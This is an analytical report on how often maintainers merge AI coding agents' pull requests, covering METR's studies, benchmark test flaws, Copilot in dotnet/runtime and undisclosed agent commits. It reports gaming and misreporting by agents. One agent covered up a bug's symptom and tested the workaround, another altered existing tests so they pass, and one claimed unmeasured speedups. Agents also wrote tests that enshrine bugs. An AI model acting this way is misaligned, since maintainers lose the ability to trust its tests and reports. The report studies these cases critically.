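METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, the most common fault in its own earlier pilot. In that pilot, described in *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. One issue was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours on each issue, and 1.3 hours on average.

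The agent passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests. Three had incomplete documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, two had other quality problems, and one got the core function wrong. Apart from errors in the core function, the 11 patches that failed had these faults about as often, so passing the tests was little evidence that the rest of the work was good.

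If maintainers accepted 39% of passing patches, as in the later study, four rejections in a row would still happen about one time in seven, so the pilot's zero out of four is not as bad as it sounds. The pilot's tasks were also far larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study. Its reviewers were not maintainers of the projects.

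A patch that needs more work before it can be merged may still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. On those figures, the agent would save time if a developer could read and understand its patch in less than the remaining 52 minutes. METR describes the estimates as very rough. They came from comparing each patch with the human solution, which a developer doing the work for the first time would not have.

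### One attempt, three projects, old models

The agents in both studies had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer. Revision is routine in ordinary projects, as Watanabe and colleagues found for Claude Code PRs, and a short comment about naming or style might have turned many of the quality rejections into merges. METR acknowledges this and does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. But the single attempt is the relevant case for a project deciding whether to let an agent merge its own patches, because no reviewer would be there to ask for changes.

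The three projects may not represent the rest of the benchmark. The models' pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to those on all 500, so the tasks were not unusually hard or easy, but the reviewers may have been unusually strict or lenient. The adjusted gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or had a stricter reviewer. Django, which supplies nearly half of the benchmark's tasks, had no reviewer. Companies with looser conventions might accept more patches.

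The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is from September 2025. The Decoder pointed out that newer models were already available when METR published. It also reported that Joel Becker, one of the researchers, thinks even two- to tenfold gaps close fast when capabilities double every three to six months.

At that pace, models would close a sevenfold gap in about 8 to 17 months. Maintainers would then merge half of a model's patches for 50-minute tasks, the task length at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests half the time. But by then newer models would also be passing tests on longer tasks, so the benchmark could still overstate what they can do. Becker's argument also assumes that mergeable work improves as fast as test-passing work, and METR's data are too noisy to show whether it does.

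The merge rates describe agents from 2024 and 2025 and are probably too low for current ones. The problem with the grading depends less on the models' age. Tests check only the behaviour that somebody wrote a test for, so they would have missed the difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 however new the models were. Nobody can infer from the study how large the gap between passing the tests and being merged is for a 2026 model, because a model that writes cleaner code could narrow it without any change to the benchmark.

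### Tests that reject good patches

Benchmark tests also fail correct patches. Of the 138 Verified tasks that OpenAI audited, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, and 18.8% had tests for behaviour that was not in the task description. One task comes from a PR to the mathematics library SymPy that fixed three issues. The description covers only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often made the requested fix and still failed.

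The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, whereas METR found a wrongly rejected patch on only one of 27 issues. The small sample and the models' strength may both explain the difference. Weak models fail mostly because their patches are wrong, but as models solve more of the sound tasks, faulty tests cause a larger share of the remaining failures. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch the tests reject, which was reasonable for the models it studied but would be riskier for later ones.

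Memorization can hide such flaws. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not specify. In its written reasoning, the model recalled a later Django release that added the parameter. A remembered fix resembles code that the project merged, so it may also look better to a maintainer. Memorization could therefore have raised both of METR's measures. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic reason to retire the benchmark, because contamination can make rival models look better than they are.

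SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark's successor, has similar problems. About 30% of its tasks are broken, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed about a third of the broken ones, even if it passed every sound task. Some of the broken tasks have tests too weak to reject incomplete fixes. Engineers working for OpenAI chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the company's AI-assisted review.

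Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. That would make pass rates easier to trust, but even a perfectly audited test couldn't detect that working code is hard to maintain.

### Benchmarks that grade more than behaviour

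Several newer benchmarks are designed to measure what maintainers care about beyond working code. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (2026) treats passing the tests as a necessary first step and then looks at other qualities of the patch. It lists duplicated logic, needless complexity and poor error handling among the problems that tests can miss.

*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) evaluates patches in a way that is closer to a merge decision. A language model reads each patch and scores it 0, 1 or 2 on clarity, design and fit with the repository. Zero means a problem serious enough to block a merge, 1 means acceptable and 2 means clearly good. The model can't run the code and must ignore test coverage, so a patch with no tests could get full marks for quality, although METR's reviewers in the pilot would have refused it.

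*SWE Atlas* (2026) includes a task in which agents write missing tests. The grader runs an agent's tests on the working code, then replaces the relevant part with an empty stub and runs them again. Good tests pass the first time and fail the second. A language model also checks whether the tests cover all the gaps, are in the right place and follow the project's conventions. Only coverage counts towards the final score, so an agent can score well while ignoring conventions that a maintainer might insist on.

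Four paid maintainers could not repeat this kind of grading for every new agent, but language models make it affordable. Somebody still has to check the model's verdicts against those of maintainers. Perfect agreement isn't possible, since METR's reviewers rejected a third of what their own projects had merged. It would be useful to test whether the model agrees with maintainers about as often as they agree with each other.

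Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) keeps the grading simple but makes the work more realistic, using ten tasks from companies' private code, such as changes to billing or tax calculations. In September 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first and succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, less than half the best score on SWE-Bench Pro. Some of the difference may be because models cannot have memorised the solutions from public code, but there are only ten tasks and they may be harder.

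### Evidence from 2026 models

Models have continued to improve quickly on work that software can check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's time horizons in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. These tasks differ from SWE-bench's, so the new horizons aren't directly comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50-minute horizon.

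Models did less well on tasks in the same report that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the idea that models are weaker where success is hard to check, but neither task involves reviewing code, so they don't show how many patches maintainers would merge.

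*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's time horizons to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. In the maintainer study, by contrast, the gap in level was robust but the trend was fragile.

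Time horizons in companies' everyday work also appear to be much shorter than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. This is at most indirect evidence that the gap METR found has persisted, because the extrapolations are not METR's measurements and everyday research differs from benchmark tasks in many ways besides stricter review.

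An interruption in access to one model more directly tested whether a better model gets more work merged. A US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and developers who had used it in Claude Code mostly went back to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared their work before and during the interruption. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article about her paper, reports that merge rates barely changed. Five model upgrades in 2026 also brought no reliable increase in merged work, while starting to use a coding agent had a much larger effect.

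Hua's comparison avoids a problem with most studies of agents, because the developers did not choose when to switch models. But they could still choose their tasks, and may have saved the hardest ones for Fable 5's return or corrected more of Opus 4.8's code themselves before opening a PR. Either would keep the merge rate steady even if the older model wrote worse patches.

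## Ten months of Copilot's agent in dotnet/runtime

Microsoft develops the core of .NET, its platform for building and running programs, in a public GitHub repository called dotnet/runtime. The repository contains about 14 million lines, and a fault in it can affect millions of developers. The .NET team started using Copilot's coding agent there in May 2025, on the day GitHub announced it. Stephen Toub, a Microsoft engineer and one of the agent's two heaviest users in the repository, reported the results in *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026). Microsoft owns GitHub and sells the agent, so it benefits from a favourable account. But he also describes the failures, and his figures are detailed enough to test some of his conclusions.

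### Lower acceptance than for people or other bots

The agent cannot open a PR in dotnet/runtime on its own. Someone with maintainer rights requested each one, often by assigning the agent an issue. The figures cover May 19, 2025 to March 22, 2026, and the acceptance rates exclude PRs that were still open.

| Author | PRs | Merged | Closed unmerged | Open | Acceptance rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
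| Microsoft staff | 3,082 | 2,556 | 377 | 149 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,411 | 1,029 | 262 | 120 | 79.7% |
| Copilot's agent | 878 | 535 | 253 | 90 | 67.9% |
| Other bots, such as Dependabot | 810 | 666 | 109 | 35 | 85.9% |

Maintainers accepted the agent's work less often than anyone else's, although one of them had asked for each PR.

The human rows include PRs written with AI help, so they don't show how people do without it. Toub's impression is that only a minority of PRs now involve no significant AI, and most of the PRs he submits involve a good deal of it. Copilot's failed attempts also stay on record. In 56 of the 788 decided agent PRs, the agent changed no lines, usually because the maintainer dropped the task or the problem no longer existed. Excluding those 56, the agent's acceptance rate is 73%.

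Toub had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, sort the 253 closed PRs by the reason they were closed. The largest group was 112 drafts that nobody reviewed and that closed automatically after 30 days without activity. The agent had taken a wrong approach in 41, and other PRs had replaced 32. Maintainers rejected the design in 20, and Toub considers another 20 to be useful explorations.

Toub blames the expired drafts on poor management of the backlog, not on the agent. Excluding them raises the agent's acceptance rate to 79%, almost the same as for outside contributors. But people's drafts can expire too, and he doesn't say how many did. Some maintainers may also have let a draft expire because they disliked it.

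### One in five merged without further changes

Many of the merged PRs needed more work after the agent's first attempt.

| Outcome | PRs | Share of decided PRs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Merged or closed | 788 | 100% |
| Merged | 535 | 68% |
| Merged with no human commits | 255 | 32% |
| Merged with no commits by anyone after the first human comment | 158 | 20% |

The last row covers 529 of the merged PRs, because rewritten histories hid the order of commits in the other six. Nobody commented on 62 of the 158, and almost all of these 62 were simple changes. The agent may have revised some of the 158 before a person commented, since Copilot's reviewing tool automatically comments on every PR in the repository. Apart from any such revisions, maintainers merged about a fifth of the decided PRs as the agent first submitted them.

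The acceptance rate is therefore more than three times the share of PRs that the agent finished before anyone asked for changes. People revise their PRs too, but Toub gives no matching figure for human-authored PRs. After the first human comment on the merged agent PRs, the agent made 1,332 commits and people made 838.

People added commits to 52.3% of the merged agent PRs, while 10.3% of merged human PRs contained commits from someone other than the author. Toub concludes that people intervene about five times as often in the agent's work. That probably overstates the difference, because a maintainer's commit counts as an intervention when she tidies up an agent PR she requested but not when she tidies up her own PR. A fairer comparison would count only commits by people who had neither written nor requested the PR.

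The acceptance rate was 86.2% for agent PRs with human commits and 55.1% for those without. People tend to repair work they already want to merge, so this difference doesn't mean a human commit would have gotten the other PRs merged. Only 45 closed PRs had human commits, so at least 67 of the 112 expired drafts had none. Excluding just those 67 raises the lower rate from 55% to 64%.

Reviewers in dotnet/runtime seem to look at the agent's work. Merged agent PRs had a median of 10 comments, versus 7 for human ones. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found more comments on Copilot's PRs than on people's across GitHub. Toub's counts include automated messages and the agent's own replies, which may account for some of the difference. But people commented on 88% of the merged agent PRs with intact histories, and Toub states that a person approved even the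 12 with no comments of any kind.

That is far more human involvement than the AIDev studies found. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites an analysis of AIDev by Khelifi and colleagues in which people intervened in a smaller share of agent PRs than of human ones. The acceptance rate in dotnet/runtime is therefore better evidence of what maintainers think of the code than most acceptance rates for agent PRs.

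Toub doesn't report how many of the agent's PRs were approved by someone other than the person who requested them. He and one colleague requested about 28% of the agent's PRs and wrote 36% of the human feedback on them.

### Why the rate rose

Maintainers accepted 41.7% of the agent's PRs from May 2025 and about 71% of those from the most recent months. Most of the rise came right after the first month, as the rate reached 69% in June, though on only 13 PRs. The rate averaged about 62% from June to October and 71% from November to March, calculated from Toub's monthly figures.

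In the first weeks, a firewall stopped the agent from downloading packages that the project needs, and nobody had given it instructions for building the code, so it was submitting changes that it could not compile or test. The repository is public, and outsiders were watching. One PR, for an iOS feature, attracted more than a hundred comments, many of them hostile, and the team had to lock the discussion. The technology site LeadDev describes another early attempt, left unmerged, in which the agent covered up the symptom of a bug and then wrote tests for the workaround.

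The team then changed the firewall settings and wrote a file of instructions that the agent reads before it starts. Maintainers accepted 38.1% of the PRs opened before the first of these changes and 69% of those opened afterwards. The first figure appears to be 8 out of 21, and with so few PRs, the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 21% to 59%. The improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

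Toub's main lesson is that "preparation matters more than the model". This is a convincing explanation for the early jump, since it happened within weeks. But the team allowed access to the packages and wrote the first instructions in the same month, so their effects can't be separated. Access may have mattered more, because an agent that can't download what a build needs can't complete it, however good the instructions are.

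The later rise has more possible causes. The team kept adding instructions, such as not to test the exact wording of error messages, which may appear in another language on some computers. Newer models became available, the agent itself improved, and maintainers learned which tasks to avoid. These causes are hard to separate because nobody gave the agent the same issues again with an older model or without the instructions. Personal experience with the agent seems to matter less, since maintainers accepted 69.2% of the PRs requested by the ten heaviest users and 66.1% of those requested by the other 60.

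The rate for March 2026 could also fall. Of that month's 140 PRs, 54 were still open when Toub collected the data, and an abandoned draft takes 30 days to expire.

### The tasks maintainers chose

Acceptance varied a lot with the type of work.

| Task | Agent PRs | Acceptance rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
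| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

Toub attributes the pattern to how much judgement a task needs. Deleting obsolete code is tedious but easy to describe. In performance work, the agent could write complicated optimizations when told exactly what to do, but it also claimed speedups it had not measured. The team therefore merges no performance PR without benchmark results, whoever wrote it. The team has also taught the agent to run benchmarks through another bot. In one PR, after disappointing results, the agent found a flaw in its approach and tried a better one, but the maintainers still closed the PR.

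On a Saturday in October 2025, Toub spent an hour assigning more than 20 old issues to the agent from his phone, and by evening he had reviewed 22 PRs. Two of the successful fixes took him five and ten minutes to review. One was a one-line change, plus tests, in code he didn't know well. He thinks finding that bug himself could have taken a day.

Another PR concerned regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. In these patterns, `^` marks the start of the text and `*` lets the item before it repeat. An issue proposed that .NET should reject `^*`, since repeating a position makes little sense. The agent made the change cleanly, but it had to alter existing tests to make them pass. When Toub read those tests, he realised the team had allowed such patterns on purpose, and closed both the PR and the issue.

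Toub considers this PR useful because investigating the question himself would have taken several hours. The PR also shows a danger of auto-merge. The agent had changed the tests along with the code, so a rule that merged any PR with passing tests would have let it remove intended behaviour. A person had to notice that the old tests reflected a deliberate decision.

The agent did worse on a request to use BCrypt, a Windows cryptography library, for an internal function. Its first version was a tangle of conditions for different operating systems, and the agent needed several rounds of feedback to move the code into separate files. The agent ran on Linux and couldn't test the Windows version. The change also made some compiled programs larger, which needed further investigation. After more than 20 commits, the PR was closed without being merged. Toub concluded that the agent was good at carrying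 out clear specifications and relatively poor at designing a solution for a large codebase.

A merged PR can also leave part of a problem unsolved. A developer reported a bug in how .NET decodes Base64, a way of writing data as plain text. The agent fixed the reported case correctly, but the developer later found other variations of the bug and opened a second PR. Toub also warns that the agent sometimes writes tests that treat a bug as correct behavior, so a later fix looks like a new bug. Tests made up 65.7% of the lines added in the agent's merged PRs, compared with 49.9% in a sample of human-written ones.

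Maintainers mostly kept the agent away from the project's C++ code, partly because so much of it is specific to one operating system. The agent's acceptance rate would probably have been lower if they had assigned issues at random. But they did give it some neglected work. A fifth of the 464 agent PRs linked to an issue dealt with issues more than two years old.

The agent's merge rate can depend a lot on which tasks it is given, as results from two related repositories suggest. Microsoft's *How the .NET MAUI Team uses GitHub Copilot for Productivity* (2025) gives merge rates for 28 days in the summer of 2025. In dotnet/android, where the team assigned the agent simpler refactoring work, 82.4% of its 17 PRs were merged. In dotnet/maui, where the team deliberately tried tasks that might be too hard, 16.7% of its 54 PRs were merged. Other authors also had a lower merge rate in dotnet/maui (52.9%,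 compared with 87.8% in dotnet/android), so differences between the repositories account for some of the gap. But the agent's merge rate was only about 5 points below other authors' in dotnet/android and 36 points below in dotnet/maui.

Toub also compares dotnet/runtime with six other repositories over the same ten months.

| Repository | What it contains | Agent PRs | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
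| dotnet/extensions | Libraries, including some for AI | 127 | 79.7% |
| modelcontextprotocol/csharp-sdk | Tools for connecting AI models to other software | 182 | 77.3% |
| dotnet/roslyn | Compilers for C# and Visual Basic | 263 | 74.7% |
| dotnet/aspnetcore | Web framework | 254 | 71.2% |
| dotnet/efcore | Database library | 129 | 69.2% |
| dotnet/runtime | Core of .NET | 878 | 67.9% |
| microsoft/aspire | Tools for cloud applications | 1,130 | 64.8% |

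He suggests that agents do better in small, new projects, citing csharp-sdk, which started in 2025. The other repositories don't fit this pattern well. Aspire dates only from 2023 but has the lowest rate, while Roslyn has decades of history and the third-highest rate. Aspire's team adopted the agent early and used it heavily, so the team may have tried more tasks that were unlikely to work.

### What three reverts can show

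Maintainers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged PRs (0.6%) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8%). Toub sees no warning sign in these rates but notes that the difference between them is too small to mean anything.

If the agent's PRs had the same revert rate as the others, we would expect about four reverts, so three is unremarkable. If their true rate were twice as high, we would expect about eight, and three or fewer would occur less than 4% of the time. If it were one and a half times as high, three or fewer would still occur about 13% of the time. The data therefore make a doubled revert rate unlikely but don't rule out a moderately higher one.

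The count also misses faults that someone repaired with an ordinary PR, and incomplete fixes like the one for Base64, because Toub searched for merged PRs with "revert" in the title. The agent's merged PRs also contained more test code, which is less likely to break a user's program.

Many faults had little time to appear before Toub counted the reverts. More than three quarters of the agent's PRs date from November 2025 or later, and the next annual version of .NET reached general release on November 10, 2026, according to Microsoft's *Announcing .NET 11* (2026). Most of the agent's code had therefore not yet been through a full release. A count of reverts from 2027 would be a much better test.

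### Nine pull requests from one flight

On January 6, 2026, Toub flew across the United States with only his phone to work on. By the time he landed, he had used the agent to open nine PRs, including a bug fix, several optimizations and a cleanup of 112 files. Maintainers eventually merged seven of them. One of the two they closed was an experiment with a new data structure, and the agent's description of the PR included a warning against merging it.

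Toub estimates that each PR needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so in a few hours he had created roughly five to nine hours of work, much of it for his colleagues. A week later, three of the PRs were still open despite his reminders. The cleanup also needed more than a quick look, because the agent had searched only part of the repository and Toub had to tell it to search the rest.

So the agent moved the bottleneck from writing code to reviewing it. Maintainers asked it for 196 PRs in February 2026. Reviewing them would have taken about 33 hours at ten minutes each, like the easier fixes from October, or 196 hours at an hour each. The maintainers requested this extra work themselves, whereas other open-source projects struggle with unwanted PRs from strangers.

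The number of people available to review has not kept up. According to *Repo Health Metrics* (2026), dotnet/runtime had about 28% fewer active maintainers in June 2026 than at its peak in 2023, and the number of open PRs per maintainer was rising. The number of people commenting on the agent's PRs rose from 12 in May 2025 to 80 in February 2026, but ten people still wrote 61% of the comments. Toub worries that the agent's output would drop sharply if the main reviewers burned out.

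He rejects lowering standards and thinks slowing the agent down would waste its potential, so he wants AI to speed up review by summarising changes and pointing people to the risky parts. That may not be enough. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a survey of 2,590 developers, reports that those who used AI review found it no easier to keep up with PRs.

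### After March 2026

Copilot's share of the merged PRs in dotnet/runtime kept growing after Toub's report, from 11% in the ten months he studied. *個人的な目線でのdotnet/runtimeの動向* (prozolic, 2026), a set of slides by an outside contributor to .NET, puts it at about 21% of the 2,945 PRs merged in 2026 up to late May. That is roughly 620 PRs in under five months, more than in all ten months of Toub's study. The slides don't count PRs closed without merging, so they don't show whether the acceptance rate changed.

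Toub has also delegated larger jobs to agents. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (September 2026), he described using them to rewrite the software that runs Copilot's agent in another programming language, producing 800,000 lines of Rust.

GitHub now lets agents open PRs without a separate request for each one. GitHub's *Automate repository tasks with GitHub Agentic Workflows* describes agents that investigate failed tests, update documentation and leave new PRs for maintainers to find in the morning. A person still decides whether to merge them. If dotnet/runtime relied on such workflows, its acceptance rate could fall even if the agent's code stayed as good, because some PRs would make changes that no maintainer had asked for.

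## Disclosed and undisclosed agents in the same repositories

Maintainers of dotnet/runtime can see which PRs come from Copilot because the agent has its own account. Elsewhere, many developers submit an agent's work under their own names, and the only signs of the agent, if any, are in the commits. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (October 2026), compared both kinds of submission with the work of people and automation bots. They studied infrastructure code, the files that tell tools such as Terraform which servers, networks and access rights to set up. A change to these files can open a network to outsiders, grant a permission or start an expensive machine once a tool applies it.

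### Four kinds of author

The study covers 349,156 PRs from 49,241 repositories, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. The researchers attributed a PR to a disclosed agent if an agent's account opened it or its metadata carried an agent's signature. They checked every commit in the remaining PRs against 14 rules for traces such as a "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line or an agent's email address, and attributed a PR to a silent agent if they found a single match. They attributed PRs with no trace to automation bots if GitHub lists the account as a bot, and to people otherwise.

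Claude Code adds its co-author line by default, and anyone who opens the list of commits can read it, so "silent" doesn't mean that the developer hid anything.

People opened 57.1% of the PRs, automation bots 31.8%, silent agents 8.0% and disclosed agents 3.1%. Agents opened fewer than 100 PRs a month before May 2025 and 8,057 in May 2026. Silent agents accounted for most of this growth, since disclosed agents never opened more than about 1,300 in a month.

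Projects merged 78.9% of PRs from people, 76.3% from disclosed agents, and 51.8% from bots. Counting the bots as people would have lowered the "human" merge rate to about 69%, and disclosed agents would have seemed to do better than people.

### Agent work without a trace

Undisclosed agent PRs are undercounted, because agent work that leaves no trace is counted as human. Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, describes an extreme case at his own startup, where he ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. His account had opened 428 merged PRs with no agent marker. He could check 342 of them against saved session records, and an agent had opened 330 of those.

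Whether an agent leaves a trace depends largely on its settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent or Human?* that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets them turn it off. Khosravani and Mockus (2026) developed the rules that Barrak and colleagues adapted, in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They identified 850,157 Claude Code commits, only 3.3% of which they could have found by looking for the agent's own account. For Codex, the same search found only 843 commits, although AIDev lists more than 800,000 of its PRs. Codex work that a developer submits without the usual branch name would therefore mostly pass as human.

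Agents' commits are hard to identify from writing style alone. Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from millions of commits and tried to detect which were agents' work. Only about a third of the commits flagged by their most precise detector were known to be an agent's. The detector relied mainly on commit messages, which are much longer in agents' commits. A typical Claude Code commit message has 73 words, compared with 10 in a person's. Some of the apparent false positives may have been agent commits that had no signature to begin with.

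Traces can also be false. In spring 2026, the code editor VS Code added a line naming Copilot as co-author even to commits that people had written with Copilot switched off (It's FOSS, *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*). Some late PRs in the silent group may therefore have been written entirely by people.

If untraced agent work fares about as well as traced agent work, both kinds of error make the measured differences between agents and people smaller than the real ones.

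### Ahead overall, behind in the same projects

Barrak and colleagues compared merge rates across all projects and then only within projects.

| Author | PRs | Median lines changed | Merge rate | Difference from people, overall | Difference from people, same repository |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 78.9% | – | – |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 302 | 87.4% | +8.5 points | −4.0 points |
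| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −10.4 points |
| Automation bots | 111,192 | 26 | 51.8% | −27.1 points | −29.9 points |

Undisclosed agents have the highest acceptance rate overall, 8.5 points above that of people. Accounting for the size of the change, the tool and the month only reduces this lead to 6.2 points. Within the same repositories, however, undisclosed agents have a lower acceptance rate than people.

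An invented example with two projects shows how this can happen.

| Project | Human PRs merged | Agent PRs merged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 90 of 100 (90%) | 783 of 900 (87%) |
| Strict | 630 of 900 (70%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Both together | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 843 of 1,000 (84.3%) |

Agents have a lower acceptance rate than people in both projects, by 3 and 10 percentage points, yet their overall rate is 12.3 points higher. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because 90% of the agents' PRs went to the project that merges nearly everything, while 90% of the human PRs went to the strict one. If the agents had divided their PRs between the projects as people did, their overall rate would have been 62.7%. A regression that compares only within projects would weight the two gaps equally here and put the agents 6.5 points behind.

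The real projects differ in the same way. Silent agents mostly work in repositories where human PRs are also more likely to be merged. Repositories with silent-agent PRs merged 86.2% of their human PRs, compared with 75.6% in the others.

Many of these easy merges are probably self-merges. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) examined 2,019 PRs by Claude Code users, who had merged 95% of them themselves. 90% had no approval from any other account. Her sample covers all kinds of code, but Claude Code leaves the kind of trace that defines a silent agent. A developer who makes every change to a personal project with Claude raises the silent agents' overall rate but doesn't affect the comparison with people, because that project has no human PRs.

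The gaps within repositories are also uncertain, with 95% intervals of about 2 to 6 points for undisclosed agents and about 6 to 15 for disclosed ones. Removing demonstration projects and limiting the influence of very active projects shrank the gaps to 2.1 points for undisclosed agents and 8.4 for disclosed ones.

### Does the label itself lower acceptance?

Disclosed agents trail people by more than undisclosed agents do, but the effect of disclosure varies by agent, which weakens the case that maintainers mark down work they know to be an agent's. Projects merged 86.6% of Copilot's PRs when a developer had pushed the agent's commits and 70.3% when the agent had opened the PR itself. Devin's rates were 65.9% and 42.8%, though the first is based on only 88 PRs. Claude's rates hardly differed, at 88.3% and 89.8%.

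A Claude Code PR normally comes from the developer's own account whether or not its description mentions Claude, and in Hua's sample that developer nearly always merged it. The developer already knows Claude was used, so Claude PRs could lack the gap seen with other agents even if the label alone puts reviewers off. Copilot and Devin open PRs from bot accounts, and Qi and colleagues found that agents' performance fixes fared differently depending on whether the PR belonged to a bot account or the operator.

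A plausible reason for the difference is that the developer's own check can weed out the failed and unfinished attempts that stay on record in Copilot's own PRs. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much unfinished work can distort such comparisons. In AIDev, projects merged 47.4% of Copilot's PRs that had a co-author line, which almost always named a person, and only 6.2% of those without one. More than half of the PRs without the line were marked as drafts.

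Within the same repositories, Copilot's gap was still 36 points. Among PRs with more than one commit, it fell to 4.8 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Only 38 of those PRs lacked the line, however, so the comparison could have missed a gap of 20 points. Devin's gap fell from 33.5 points to 1.6 when PRs were compared within the same repositories. Neither check has been applied to the rates that Barrak and colleagues give for Copilot and Devin.

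The gap of 8.4 points stayed the same when the researchers accounted for the type of change, even though disclosed agents more often created new infrastructure (34.0% of their PRs, compared with 21.4% of people's) and less often extended existing infrastructure (7.5% compared with 20.2%). These types are broad, however, so a small module and a whole new environment both count as creations. The people using the agents may also differ within a project, for instance if newcomers rely on Copilot's own PRs while experienced members run an agent on their own computers.

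An experiment can separate the effect of a label from the quality of the code. Repairnator's team gave its bot a human name but never measured how a bot's name would have affected acceptance. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. For each reviewer, they randomly varied whether the commit message mentioned AI use and whether the author was a junior or a principal engineer. Mentioning AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, but the junior title lowered both ratings.

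Almost all of these engineers (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves, which may be why they didn't mind the label. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Gai and colleagues at a Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent if they had used AI. Reviewers who had adopted AI themselves showed almost no such bias. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have overlooked the label, since few mentioned it in their feedback.

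Reviewers are more sceptical when researchers ask them directly. In the survey *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), respondents were less willing to accept an AI-generated change than a human one without further explanation, even when CI had passed, for all eight types of change. For refactoring, 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom reported less initial trust in AI-authored PRs. They gave more weight to the expertise of the person who had prompted the AI and valued a clear statement of who was responsible for the code. But people may not act on such views. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits and found that those crediting an AI tool drew only slightly more scrutiny and no backlash.

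The label therefore seems to do little harm when a colleague is responsible for the work and the reviewers use AI too. The Microsoft experiment always named a person as the author, so it can't show how the same engineers would treat a PR from a bot account. An older experiment by Huang and colleagues, cited by Butler and colleagues, presented some patches as written entirely by a machine, and engineers rejected those more often. It predates language models, so attitudes may have changed.

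Developers who expect AI use to be penalized have a reason not to disclose it. Nearly half of the open-source AI policies in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) require disclosure, but *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) found that only 13.9% of the PRs that maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work disclosed AI use at the start.

### Why the others closed

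Barrak and colleagues had a language model sort 38,262 PRs that closed without a merge by the reason for closing. They then checked a sample by hand and corrected each reason's share for the model's errors.

| Reason for closing | People | Automation bots | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Superseded | 12.8% | 69.6% | 21.7% | 10.8% |
| Not meant to be merged | 28.7% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
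| Discarded by author or requester | 7.0% | 3.4% | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Rejected by a maintainer | 5.0% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| Abandoned or duplicate | 4.6% | 1.7% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
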